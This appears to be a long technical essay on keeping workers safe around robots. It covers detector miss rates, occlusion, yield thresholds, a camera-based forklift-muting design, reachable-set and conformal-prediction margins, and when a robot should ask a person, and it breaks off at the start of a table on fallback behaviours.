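The detector, the software that looks for people in the images, can return an empty list for three reasons. The space around the arm may be empty, the detector may have missed a worker in plain view, or a worker may be standing behind the shelf, where no camera could show them. A better detector would find more of the workers in view but none of those behind the shelf.

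### What a clear frame is worth

Suppose somebody is near the arm 2% of the time, and the detector misses a person in view in 10% of frames but never raises a false alarm. Out of 10,000 frames, 200 have a person nearby, and the detector misses 20 of them. It also finds nobody in the 9,800 frames where nobody is near. A person is therefore present in 20 of the 9,820 frames in which the detector finds nobody, so one clear frame lowers the chance that somebody is nearby from 2% to about 0.2%.

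After $n$ clear frames in a row, the chance is

$$P_n = \frac{p\,m^n}{p\,m^n + 1 - p},$$

where $p$ is the chance beforehand and $m$ is the miss rate. The formula ignores false alarms, which hardly matter here, and assumes that each miss is independent of the last. On that assumption, three frames (a tenth of a second of video) bring the chance down to 0.002%.

If a person nearby could only be behind the shelf, $m$ is 1 and the chance stays at 2% after any number of frames. Most layouts mix the two cases. If a person near the arm is behind the shelf a quarter of the time, the chance falls to 0.66% after one clear frame and levels off at about 0.51% after more.

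A person detector's misses are rarely independent across video frames. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so whatever caused a miss in the first is usually still present in the second. For example, if the detector's training images contained few people crouching with their backs to the camera, it may miss a worker in that posture until they stand up. A second camera at another angle gives better evidence than a second frame, but its misses are still correlated with the first camera's if both feed the same neural network or face the same glare.

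An average miss rate of 10% can therefore describe either a detector that misses every worker in a random tenth of frames or one that finds nine out of ten workers in every frame but always misses the same one.

| Clear frames in a row | Random misses | Same tenth of workers always missed | Anyone near is behind the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
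| 3 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2% |

Real detectors probably fall between the two middle columns. Counting only misses per frame can't show where they fall, so engineers also need to record how long each miss lasts.

### When a small chance is enough to yield

A simple rule is to yield when the probability of a person, times the harm of carrying on if a person is there, exceeds the cost of yielding:

$$P \times H > C, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{C}{H}.$$

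If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as yielding, the arm should yield whenever the chance of a person is above one in 10,000. After one frame in which the detector finds no one, the chance is still 20 times this threshold. Three such frames are enough for the arm to carry on if the detector's misses are random, but no number of frames is enough if it misses the same one in ten workers every time. For more frames to bring the chance below the threshold, the detector must persistently miss fewer than about 0.5% of workers. The 2% chance that someone is behind the shelf is 200 times the threshold, so the arm should yield.

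The rule requires an accurate probability, and a neural network's confidence score can't be treated as one until someone has checked it against outcomes. The rule also requires yielding to prevent the harm, which it doesn't do if the arm stops while pressing on a hand. $H$ is an average, so it combines harms as different as a bruise and a crushed skull into one number.

The ratio of 10,000 is also less cautious than it sounds. If yielding means a two-second pause, the ratio equates the harm with 20,000 seconds of lost packing, or about five and a half hours. An arm that decided afresh every two seconds and always stayed just under the threshold would, on average, keep moving with somebody near it 1.4 times in an eight-hour shift. That might be tolerable if the worst outcome were a nudge from a padded gripper. For a serious injury, a ratio of a million or more seems easier to defend, and the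 detector must then persistently miss no more than about one worker in 20,000.

Many people will object to setting any ratio between injury and lost time. The warehouse gains the two seconds, but the worker risks the broken finger, usually without having had a say in the ratio. Weighing harm against lost time also justifies more danger on a busier production line, because each pause loses more output. The reply is that an arm that keeps moving when there is a 0.2% chance of a person nearby already implies such a ratio, and writing it down at least lets people challenge it.

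Safety standards fix the limit first, which avoids trading safety against throughput. The 140 N force limit for the chest stays the same however much throughput a stop loses, and the builder has to work within it. Weighing throughput against the risk of injury is probably best kept for choices inside such limits, such as whether to slow down early for someone who may only be walking past.

### What scanners and learned detectors miss

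A safety-rated laser scanner stops the arm for anything in its zone that reflects light, even a loose sheet of cardboard. It doesn't have to recognise people, so it won't misclassify someone in an odd posture. Most of its blind spots are geometric, so an engineer can find them on a drawing.

The gap under the monitored area is one example. DGUV reports a field test in which 43 school pupils, aged 14 or over, tried to crawl beneath an invisible detection zone. With the zone 300 mm above the floor, 41 succeeded. At 200 mm, only one did. Lowering the zone by 100 mm therefore prevented almost all undetected entries in this test, and the change requires no retraining of the controller.

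3D sensors have blind spots too. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a test protocol for lidar (laser ranging) sensors, calls the areas hidden from a sensor "grey zones". If a worker stands entirely in a grey zone, the software leaves them out of its distance calculation. If only an outstretched arm is in the grey zone, the software measures the distance to the torso, and may calculate that the worker is retreating while their hand moves towards the robot. To test for this, testers place the sensor behind a dummy whose arm points at the robot. The test succeeds only if the software adds a generous margin for what the sensor cannot detect.

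COVR also warns about thin objects. Neighbouring scan lines should be no more than 5 to 6 cm apart where the person stands so that they detect an arm reliably, but a stick carried in front of the body may slip between them. A second sensor can remove grey zones, but the extra computing may lower the frame rate. If the rate fell from ten frames a second to five, the packing arm at full speed would need another 0.26 m of separation.

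A learned detector can distinguish a worker from a trolley, so the arm can keep working while goods roll past. It can also find a hand among cartons, which a scanner near the floor can't do. But it can miss people in situations its training images lacked, including combinations of posture, clothing and light that nobody thought to list, which makes it difficult to certify.

The safest combination lets each device slow or stop the arm, but not cancel a slowdown or stop triggered by the other. The learned detector can slow the arm early for a person, and the scanner can still stop it for anything that comes too close. This loses some of the detector's benefit, because the arm will also stop when the trolley comes too close.

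### Treating unseen space as occupied

When the sensors can't show whether somebody is behind a shelf, the controller can assume that somebody is. It divides the room into small cells and traces a line from each camera or scanner to the first surface in the way. It marks the cells along the line as empty and those behind the surface as unseen. The controller then places an imaginary worker in the unseen cell nearest the arm, walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and applies the ordinary separation rule to that worker.

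How much the separation rule slows the packing arm depends mostly on the layout. The arm can run at full speed if the edge of the shelf is at least 1.15 m away. With the edge at 0.80 m, a move that would otherwise run at full speed takes about 1.75 times as long, and at 0.60 m about 3.4 times. This slowdown applies all day, including the 98% of the time when nobody is near. Moving the shelf back 35 cm from 0.80 m would remove the slowdown and would probably cost less than any improvement to the software.

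The arm and its load can also block the robot's view. In its overview of a camera-based safety system, NVIDIA lists walls, payloads, workers and vehicles among the things that block a robot's onboard sensors. A large carton in the gripper hides whatever is beyond it from a wrist camera, and the hidden cells are very close to the arm. Applied strictly, the rule would bring the arm almost to a halt whenever it picked up a box.

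The controller can relax the rule by remembering that a camera has just seen a cell empty, and treating the cell as empty until someone could have walked there from an unseen cell. If the nearest unseen cell is 3.2 m away, the walk takes two seconds at walking speed, long enough for the carton to pass in front of the camera and out again. The calculation fails if someone runs, or if an earlier frame wrongly recorded the cell as empty.

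DGUV applies the same principle to sensors mounted above a robot. An object held up near such a sensor hides part of the monitored zone below it, and a person could walk through that part unseen. DGUV therefore requires the zone to extend upwards in a cone as far as the sensor, so that the object counts as an intrusion and triggers a stop. The drawback is that a raised sheet of cardboard will stop the robot even when nobody is beneath it.

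For the shelf, the pricing rule gives the same result as the worst-case rule, because 2% is far above any sensible threshold. The two rules differ where a person is possible but very unlikely, such as in a locked cage that maintenance staff enter twice a year. The worst-case rule slows the arm for the cage every working day. A lock switch that signals when the door opens would be better than either rule.

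### How well general models judge a collision

A vision-language model (VLM) that plans the robot's work could also watch for danger. To test this, *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. In half the episodes the robot follows the person, and in the other half it rearranges objects beside the person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

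Each test clip shows three moments from an episode. In one task, the model must decide whether the robot is safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it must warn of either kind of contact before it happens, usually less than a second ahead. Wang and colleagues used 450 clips for each task and supplied colour images, depth images or both, from several viewpoints. They scored the models with Macro-F1, which is the average of a model's ratings on the three answers. Each rating combines how many of the real cases the model found with how often it was right when it gave that answer.

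The table gives the results with colour images from onboard and nearby cameras combined. The false alarms are for near misses, in which the robot and the person came within 1.5 m of each other without touching.

| | Macro-F1, current state | Macro-F1, early warning | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 49% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46% | 41% | 34% |
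| Human expert | 74% | 75% | 22% |

No other combination of images scored above 56% on either task. The human score is a rough reference point because it comes from a single expert who saw only some of the clips.

The false alarms may be less serious than they look, because a robot moving at 1.0 m/s within 1.15 m of a person would already have to slow down under the separation rule in the packing example, and some near misses in the benchmark were probably that close. The misses are more serious. On average, the models gave the right warning for 57% of imminent collisions with the person and recognised 39% of those already happening. They did even worse with walls and furniture, partly because they identified the person as the hazard when the robot was heading for a table.

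An overhead map of the room showing everyone's path cut false alarms to 34% for GPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for Gemini Robotics-ER. But the simulator always has the person's location. In a warehouse, a tracker would have to produce the map, which would omit any worker the tracker missed.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real robot among walking people. It correctly classified whether the robot was currently too close in 52% of clips, about chance level, and raised an alarm on 10 of 12 near misses. Its answers almost always followed from its own distance estimates, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the motion-capture measurements (0.24 on one task and 0.44 on the other). The model seems to have detected the people but estimated their distance poorly.

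Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores describe the models of spring 2026. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects people better, which would reduce misses but would not by itself correct inaccurate distance estimates.

### NVIDIA's outside-in design

Cameras on a building's walls can see around obstacles that block the robot's own sensors. The chipmaker NVIDIA published a design for this in 2026, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's onboard safety sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The outside system mutes the onboard safety functions while no one is nearby and restores them when someone appears.

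The wall cameras feed a neural network that detects and tracks people and forklifts. The software turns their movements into simple events, such as a person crossing a line at the trailer door or entering a restricted area in front of it. Another component merges the events from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.

Meanwhile, a separate monitor checks whether the camera images are still fit to use. A detector's measured accuracy applies only to images like those it was trained on; others are called out-of-distribution inputs. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a monitor that first records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour over a set time, then compares live images with that record. It can flag fog on the lens, lost focus, a failed lamp or a broken video stream. At start-up, it treats every camera as untrusted until it has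 received a run of healthy frames.

The last component controls whether the forklift's safety functions are muted, using a rule that takes up a few lines of code in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*. It mutes them if the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the trailer or the restricted area. Otherwise, it turns them back on. This component can run on a part of the chip that is isolated from the neural networks, so the decision logic can keep running if the detector crashes.

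In NVIDIA's account, if camera input degrades, the monitor raises an alert and the decision component reactivates the onboard safety functions until conditions recover. This is the right fallback because the forklift's own sensors do not depend on the lighting in the loading bay. The forklift then runs slowly again, which delays work but puts nobody at risk.

### The risk of muting when the area looks clear

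When a detector misses a person, the robot's other protections normally stay in place, but in the trailer a miss causes the system to switch one off. The detector's miss rate therefore directly affects the worker's safety in the place where they have the least room to get away.

The way the software counts people makes a miss last longer. It adds one when a person crosses the line into the trailer and subtracts one when they leave. If it misses a worker's entry, the count stays at zero while the worker is inside, and later clear frames of the loading bay don't correct it. With the earlier illustrative figures, a 2% chance of an entry and a 10% chance of missing it, someone would be inside on 0.2% of the occasions when the count was zero. A tracker that follows people over many frames should miss fewer than 10% of crossings, but the improvement depends on how correlated its misses are across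 frames.

The image monitor covers only part of this risk because it detects changes in the picture as a whole, such as fog or darkness. A sharp, well-lit image of a worker crouching behind a pallet has normal brightness and contrast, so the monitor will pass it even if the detector misses the worker.

The fallback also appears narrower in the software than in NVIDIA's summary. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* lists the faults that force the system into its safe state, and the relevant one requires all safety-relevant cameras to be invalid. When only one camera is invalid, the decision component discards that camera's events. If that camera is the only one with a good view of the trailer door, the system could discard a correct detection of a worker going in and keep the forklift's safety functions muted. A safer rule would restore the safety functions when any camera reports a person, even a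 foggy one, but accept a report that the area is clear only from a healthy camera.

Silent message failures can cause the same problem. According to the guide, some failures produce no error, only an absence of events, which is also what an empty loading bay produces. A timeout on old decisions may catch some of these failures. But the sample program that stands in for the forklift reports a lost connection only after ten missed heartbeats, about 55 seconds at the default settings. A forklift that kept executing its last command could stay muted that whole time.

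After a listed fault, the system stays in its safe state until it receives a release request. NVIDIA tells operators to check the area before sending one, because the decision component "cannot see the work area". But restarting the program on the forklift's side also sends a release request automatically, which succeeds if the fault has cleared, even if nobody has looked inside the trailer.

The software is unfinished, and some of these gaps may close. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* label version 1.3 as early access and warn against using its alpha features in production. They also say that when a new preview monitor finds a fault in the detection software, the system stops acting on events instead of ordering a safe state. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* says the trailer example is validated for only one forklift at a time, because commands may not reach the right forklift when there are several.

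TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept, and the idea is sound where the alternative is to mute the sensors in every trailer by default. But muting should require continuous positive evidence. Each permission to mute could expire after a fraction of a second unless a working camera with a view of the door renewed it, and the forklift could drive slowly enough to stop short of a person using its remaining sensors. This would lose some of the time saved, but much less than crawling through every trailer does.

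## Uncertainty about where a person will move and what they want

After the cameras have found the worker, the arm still has to leave room for the worker's next movement. The two main ways to decide how much room to leave are worst-case and probabilistic planning. A worst-case planner keeps the arm clear of everywhere the worker could reach, while a probabilistic planner keeps it clear of where the worker is likely to move, with a small chance that the prediction is wrong.

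### Everything a hand could reach

A person's reachable set contains all the places they could occupy within a given time without exceeding a stated speed. For a hand at a known position with an assumed top speed of 1.6 m/s, the reachable set is a ball around that position.

| Time ahead | Radius | Area seen from above | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.32 m² | 0.14 m³ |
| 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.3 m² | 1.1 m³ |
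| 1 s | 1.60 m | 8.0 m² | 17 m³ |

Looking five times further ahead multiplies the area a person could reach by 25 and the volume by 125. If the controller looks 0.2 s ahead, the arm can still work at the other end of a large box from the person, but at 1 s the region the person could reach covers the whole packing station.

A worst-case planner therefore depends on how quickly the robot can stop, because it only has to look that far ahead. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) compute all the space a person could occupy before the robot stops. They enclose each body part and each robot link in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) and accept a motion only if no robot capsule overlaps a human one. The packing arm needs 0.4 s to react and brake from full speed, so it has to stay outside the 0.64 m ball. Thumm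 and colleagues report that such planners let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as sensors track the person's pose continuously. A hand covers 0.2 m in an eighth of a second, so the robot is presumably moving slowly at that distance.

The worst-case approach is attractive because it needs no theory of human behaviour. But it assumes a maximum human speed, which someone grabbing at a falling carton may well exceed. Thumm and Althoff use 2 m/s for every joint, which makes the volume of the ball a joint could reach in 0.2 s almost twice as large as at 1.6 m/s. The planner also needs a bound on the sensor's error and delay. At 1.6 m/s, an error of 5 cm and a delay of 0.1 s increase the ball's radius for 0.2 s from 0.32 m to 0.53 m and more than quadruple its volume.

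Like the separation formula, the ball does not depend on how likely a movement is, so the robot gives a palm resting on the rim of the box as much room as one swinging towards the gripper.

### Forecasts that widen when people surprise them

A probabilistic planner forecasts how likely the person is to be in each place at each future moment, and rejects any motion whose chance of a collision exceeds a threshold. The danger is that the forecast may be confident but wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by having the planner estimate how reliable its model of the person is.

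The model assumes that people mostly choose moves that serve a goal:

$$P(u \mid x; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the person's position, $u$ is their next move, $\theta$ is their goal and $Q$ scores how well the move serves that goal. Cognitive scientists call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person moves at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always take the best move. Fisac and colleagues instead take a low $\beta$ to mean that the model explains this person badly, which can happen even if the person is perfectly rational. The person may, for example, be walking round a puddle that isn't on the robot's map.

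Suppose a worker is heading for a distant door and can step one metre towards it, to either side, or back. A sideways step makes the walk 1 m longer than necessary and a step back makes it 2 m longer. With $\beta = 10$, the model gives the forward step a probability of 99.99%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives the forward step 26%, each sideways step 25% and the step back 24%.

After each observed move, the planner updates its belief about $\beta$ by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old belief in each value by the probability that this value gave to the move:

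$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto P(u \mid x; \beta, \theta)\, b_{\text{old}}(\beta).$$

If the planner starts out 99% sure that $\beta$ is 10 rather than 0.05, a single sideways step cuts that belief to about 2%. The forecast then spreads in every direction and the robot gives the worker more room. Five forward steps in a row bring the belief back above 90%. This fast drop and slow recovery is desirable near people. The real system tracks about ten values of $\beta$ and gradually discounts old observations.

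Fisac and colleagues tested their adaptive planner against planners that held $\beta$ at 10 or 0.05, using a simulated drone and 48 recorded walks by 16 people. All three planners did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal the drone knew. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive planner kept a greater distance from them than the other two and also arrived sooner. When people turned towards an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster.

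The recorded walkers couldn't respond to the drone, so the test doesn't show how the controller handles people who dodge, stare or stop. The 1% collision threshold is also high for a heavy arm. An arm that made 100 separate moves a day near people at this limit would collide with someone about once a day.

A fixed threshold can also make a robot less cautious when the forecast is wide. In the drone example, the person walks at 1 m/s and the drone has to stay out of a 0.3 m square centred on them. A forecast spread evenly over everywhere the person could reach in 2 s would put only 0.7% of the probability in any one such square, so the drone could plan a path through the middle. A less certain forecast would therefore make each spot look safer. The effect is probably modest, because real forecasts are less even, the planner enlarges the square to allow for tracking error, and it replans as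 the person gets closer. But it may explain why the planner with permanently low confidence flew closer to people at the spill than the adaptive one did.

### A margin from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction starts from the forecast's record and needs no theory of why people move. Engineers let the system forecast where a worker's hand will be in 0.4 s, measure how far off it was, and repeat this 99 times. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they allow the margin to fail 5% of the time, they take the 95th smallest error as the margin. The general rule, for $N$ errors and an allowance $\alpha$, is to take the error with rank

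$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

which here is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$.

If the next forecast error comes from the same source as the first 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the first 99. So if that 95th smallest error is 18 cm, the hand will be within 18 cm of its forecast position at least 95% of the time. A worst-case planner would have kept clear of everything within 64 cm of the hand's current position.

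The result holds for any forecaster, including an opaque neural network, and a poor forecaster gets a larger margin. A margin for the hand's position at 0.4 s doesn't cover the hand's path to that position. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, score each recording by its largest forecast error at any moment, so that the margin covers the whole movement.

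Allowing fewer failures requires more recordings. A 5% allowance needs at least 19, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them. An allowance of one in 10,000, the illustrative yield threshold for the shelf, needs at least 9,999 recordings, and one in a million needs 999,999. No statistical method can avoid this, because 99 movements contain almost no information about what happens once in 10,000.

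### When people react to the robot

The reasoning assumes that future people will resemble past ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. New staff, a night shift or a larger type of carton can each violate it. These changes come from outside the robot, and a supervisor may notice them.

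The robot can also change how people move, so that past prediction errors no longer represent current ones. For example, workers recorded beside a slow arm learn to reach in casually. Engineers compute a small margin from those recordings, which lets the arm move faster, and workers then start to snatch their hands back or hesitate halfway. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift because the system causes it.

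Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. They deliberately used a forecaster that didn't account for the pedestrian shying away from the car. They calibrated a margin of about 0.54 m once, on pedestrians who didn't react. When pedestrians did react, the share who stayed within the margin fell from the 90% target to nearly zero. A pedestrian can leave the margin without being hit, and one who shies away often leaves it in the safe direction, but the 90% guarantee no longer held. Recalibrating after every change to the car's plan didn't fix this at first, because each new margin changed the plan again.

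Their remedy adds an allowance for the reaction. The planner starts with a margin large enough to be safe under any plan, records people's behaviour under the current plan, and computes the conformal margin $q$. Before adopting a new plan it uses

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + M,$$

where $M$ bounds how far people's paths could shift when the plan changes. A small change of plan needs only a small $M$, so the margin shrinks in steps. In the simulation it settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

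The weak point is $M$, which requires a limit on how strongly people respond to a change in the robot's motion. It is unclear how a warehouse would get this limit, and if engineers estimate it from data, the guarantee depends on the estimate being accurate. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead recomputes the margin for each candidate plan using simulated people who react to that plan, so the margin depends on how accurately the simulator models those reactions.

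How much this matters depends on how strongly people react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also flew a simulated drone among five others that had learned to avoid collisions, and even the methods without the allowance had no collisions. For the packing arm, a sensible routine would be to change the margin in small steps, record the workers again after each step, and keep the worst-case limit in force throughout.

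### What an average guarantee leaves out

Even when the premise holds, 95% is an average over all the recordings. Suppose nine in ten recordings show a worker walking past and one in ten shows a worker reaching into the box. A margin that holds for 99% of the walkers and 59% of the reachers holds for 95% overall, so the guarantee is met even though the margin fails about four times in ten for the people closest to the gripper. Separate margins for walking and reaching would fix this case, but they would require more recordings and a way to tell the two apart in time.

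The figure is also an average over the data sets the engineers could have collected. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of guarantee from one that holds for the particular data set they have. With 99 errors, about one data set in a hundred gives a margin that holds less than 89% of the time. Ren and colleagues guard against this by calibrating more strictly, so that their one set of 400 examples delivers the promised rate with 99% confidence.

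The guarantee also accounts for the number of misses but not their size, so a hand 1 cm outside the margin counts the same as one 50 cm outside, on the far side of the gripper.

### Controlling the size of the error

Conformal risk control addresses that last gap by bounding the average loss. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to set the margin in a safety filter for a robot that moves among pedestrians.

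The filter measures safety by $h = d^2 - R^2$, where $d$ is the distance to a person and $R$ is 1 m. It lets $h$ shrink only gradually, by requiring that

$$B = \dot h + h - \eta \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\eta$ is a small allowance for the gap between control steps. Since $B$ depends on the person's next move, the robot can only compute a forecast of it, $\hat B$. Gonzales and colleagues therefore require $\hat B$ to be at least $\lambda$, a safety margin, and define the loss as the part of the forecast error that the margin fails to absorb:

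$$L(\lambda) = \max\{0,\; |B - \hat B| - \lambda\}.$$

The method uses the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the average loss at or below 0.01. If the error were 0.1 in nine recordings and 0.6 in a tenth, a margin of 0.5 would be enough, because it leaves a loss of 0.1 in one recording out of ten, an average of 0.01. The full method also gives recent data more weight and corrects for small samples. A small neural network then learns to predict the right $\lambda$ from the current positions, the distance and $\hat B$, so the robot can act less cautiously when people's movements are easy to predict.

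The table gives the share of simulated runs with each outcome. The crowd test used a pedestrian model trained on real recordings, with 100 runs in each of five layouts. In the 100 head-on runs, a person randomly passed the robot on the left or the right.

| | No margin | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: collision | 38.8% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Crowd: safety limit violated | 81.4% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
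| Crowd: goal reached | 96.4% | 31.6% | 84.8% |
| Head-on: collision | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| Head-on: safety limit violated | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Head-on: goal reached | 100% | 14% | 78% |

The adaptive margin is clearly the best compromise here, but it is far from safe enough to use beside a worker. It violated the safety limit in more than half of the crowd runs and collided in one out of 33.

Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% safety target and attribute this to the network's imperfect estimates of $\lambda$. The algorithm that runs on the robot, as they describe it, also applies $\lambda$ without the addition to the margin that their theorem uses to turn an average loss of 0.01 into 99% certainty. That addition is at least 1, and with it a robot standing still beside a motionless person would need to be about 1.4 m away instead of 1 m. The theorem also covers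 only a single control step. A head-on run has 80 steps, and if each were independently safe with 99% probability, only 45% of runs would stay safe throughout.

The pedestrian recordings contained no robots, so the assumption that future people will resemble those recorded is again in doubt. Gonzales and colleagues list such mismatches among the method's limitations.

### When caution leaves no acceptable motion

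In the head-on test, the robot with the fixed margin almost never hit anyone, but it also almost never reached its destination. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a scene is complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Large reachable sets are one cause of freezing. If there is one person for every 8 m² of floor, the areas they could reach within a second add up to the area of the whole floor. With forecasts, the uncertainty about each person grows more slowly, but it still grows until no gap remains. Better forecasts prevent freezing in sparse crowds but may not in dense ones.

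Trautman argues in a 2012 doctoral thesis that even perfect forecasts would not be enough. When people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner given each person's exact path still finds no gap, because it treats those paths as fixed. In one cafeteria run, a robot that planned this way swerved so far to make room for people that it hit a wall. People in the same room slipped between one another easily because each expected the others to give way a little.

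One way to address freezing is to let the robot expect people to make room for it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) forecast everyone's path together, including the robot's. Their model multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor that makes a combination of paths unlikely if any two come too close. The robot then follows its own path in the most likely combination, in which it and the people make some room for each other.

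They tested this over about three months in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross 6 m of floor. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was managing to avoid the other, at which point an operator stopped it. A planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the planner that expected cooperation was unsafe in 19% of 108. A simpler cooperative planner, which assumed a single known goal for each person, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. Expecting cooperation therefore mattered more than forecasting individuals well. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed for any likely collision, was always safe but made no progress when the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre.

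Nearly one run in five is still a poor record for a robot that relies on people to move. Why they moved also matters. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, diners hardly noticed the robot until the researchers gave it a torso-sized frame, a face and a sun hat. Signs warned people about it, and the operator who stayed within a few metres probably influenced them too. A worker carrying a stack of cartons or facing away can't make room for an arm they haven't seen. Planning on people stepping aside also raises a fairness problem, because it makes them do part of the robot's yielding.

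*Frozone* (2020) shows that a robot can avoid some freezing without this assumption. The robot identifies the pedestrians likely to box it in, computes the zone where that would happen, and steers away early. The method is for moderate crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the robot needs free space to steer into, which a narrow aisle may not have.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) notes that freezing affects collaborative factory robots as well as robots in crowds, and that milder forms appear at low densities, when a robot moves forward too timidly or pushes in too fast. The packing arm freezes whenever a hand stays in the box and the planner treats the whole box as the hand's reachable set. Freezing is at least safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but the arm packs fewer cartons.

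The two positions are compatible if they apply to different stretches of time. For the 0.4 s that the packing arm needs to stop, the controller should allow for every movement in the worst-case set, and no forecast should be able to shrink that set. Beyond that, the controller can still change the arm's path, so a wrong forecast leads to a detour or an extra stop. The controller can therefore plan this later motion on the forecast that the worker will probably walk on, or will lean back when the arm approaches. The robot then moves more smoothly when people cooperate and still stops when they don't.

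### A hand in the box

Neither predicted hand position shows why the worker is reaching. The worker may be taking out a damaged carton, helping with a flap, or just reaching through to pick up a roll of tape on the far side. If the worker is only getting the tape, the arm could go on working elsewhere as soon as the hand is far enough away.

For the first few tenths of a second these movements can look identical, so even a perfect forecast of the hand's path over that time would not distinguish them. Longer observation often will. Fisac and colleagues' model can treat the goal $\theta$ as unknown and update the probabilities of $\theta$ and $\beta$ together. Probabilities of purposes can be updated in the same way. Suppose that, from experience at this station, 20% of hands in the box are taking, 50% are helping and 30% are passing. The hand then closes on a carton, which happens in 80% of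 cases of taking, 10% of helping and 5% of passing. The chance of taking rises to 71%, with 22% for helping and 7% for passing. If the hand then lifts the carton, which is 90% likely if the person is taking it and 5% likely otherwise, the chance of taking reaches 98%.

This requires a list of purposes, and a worker may have one that nobody listed, such as finding a dropped ring. A low confidence parameter $\beta$ for every listed purpose is a sign that the right one is missing. The controller should then treat the purpose as unknown, even if one listed option fits better than the rest.

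### When the robot should ask

It makes sense for the robot to ask a person what they are doing when the plausible purposes call for different actions. If the arm should wait until the hand is out whether the person is taking something or helping, it can wait without knowing which. If the actions differ but another half second of watching would show which purpose is right, watching is usually better than interrupting the person.

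Ren and colleagues developed KnowNo, a procedure for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model generates up to four next steps for the robot, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a confidence to each. Language models often give wrong answers high confidence, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that the correct option's confidence exceeded in, say, 85% of past scenarios. It keeps every option above that threshold. If one remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

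At a level of 20%, both taking and helping would still be possibilities after the hand had closed on the carton, so the arm would ask. Once the hand had lifted the carton, only taking would remain, and the arm would not need to ask.

In a kitchen test with a mobile robot and a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked. In a sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. These rates of asking are high, but the experiments used language models from 2023, and the rate depends heavily on the model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, KnowNo had to ask in 86% of the kitchen scenarios to maintain its success rate, so robots using stronger models should need to ask less.

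KnowNo assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot has recognised the objects and can carry out the chosen step. Its guarantee also holds only on average. If only 5% of hands in the box are passing, the procedure could leave out that option every time and still meet an 85% target. A 15% error rate may be tolerable for choosing a bowl, but not for deciding whether to lower a carton when someone's fingers may be underneath.

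A person needs a second or more to understand a question and answer it, and the gripper can reach their hand much sooner. The arm therefore has to be still, or slow enough for harmless contact, before it asks, and the answer can settle only what it does with its task. Until the answer comes, the arm should assume the person has the purpose that calls for the most caution of those it hasn't ruled out. Trautman and colleagues observed that people find a completely stopped robot hard to read, since it might be switched off or waiting for them. Asking "Are you taking that one out?" shows the worker that it is waiting.

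## What the robot should do when it yields

Fallback behaviours are the actions a robot takes when it can't confirm that its intended action is safe. One use for them is waiting safely for the worker's answer. The table lists them roughly in order of how much the robot gives up.

| Fallback | What the robot gives up | What must be true for it to be safe |
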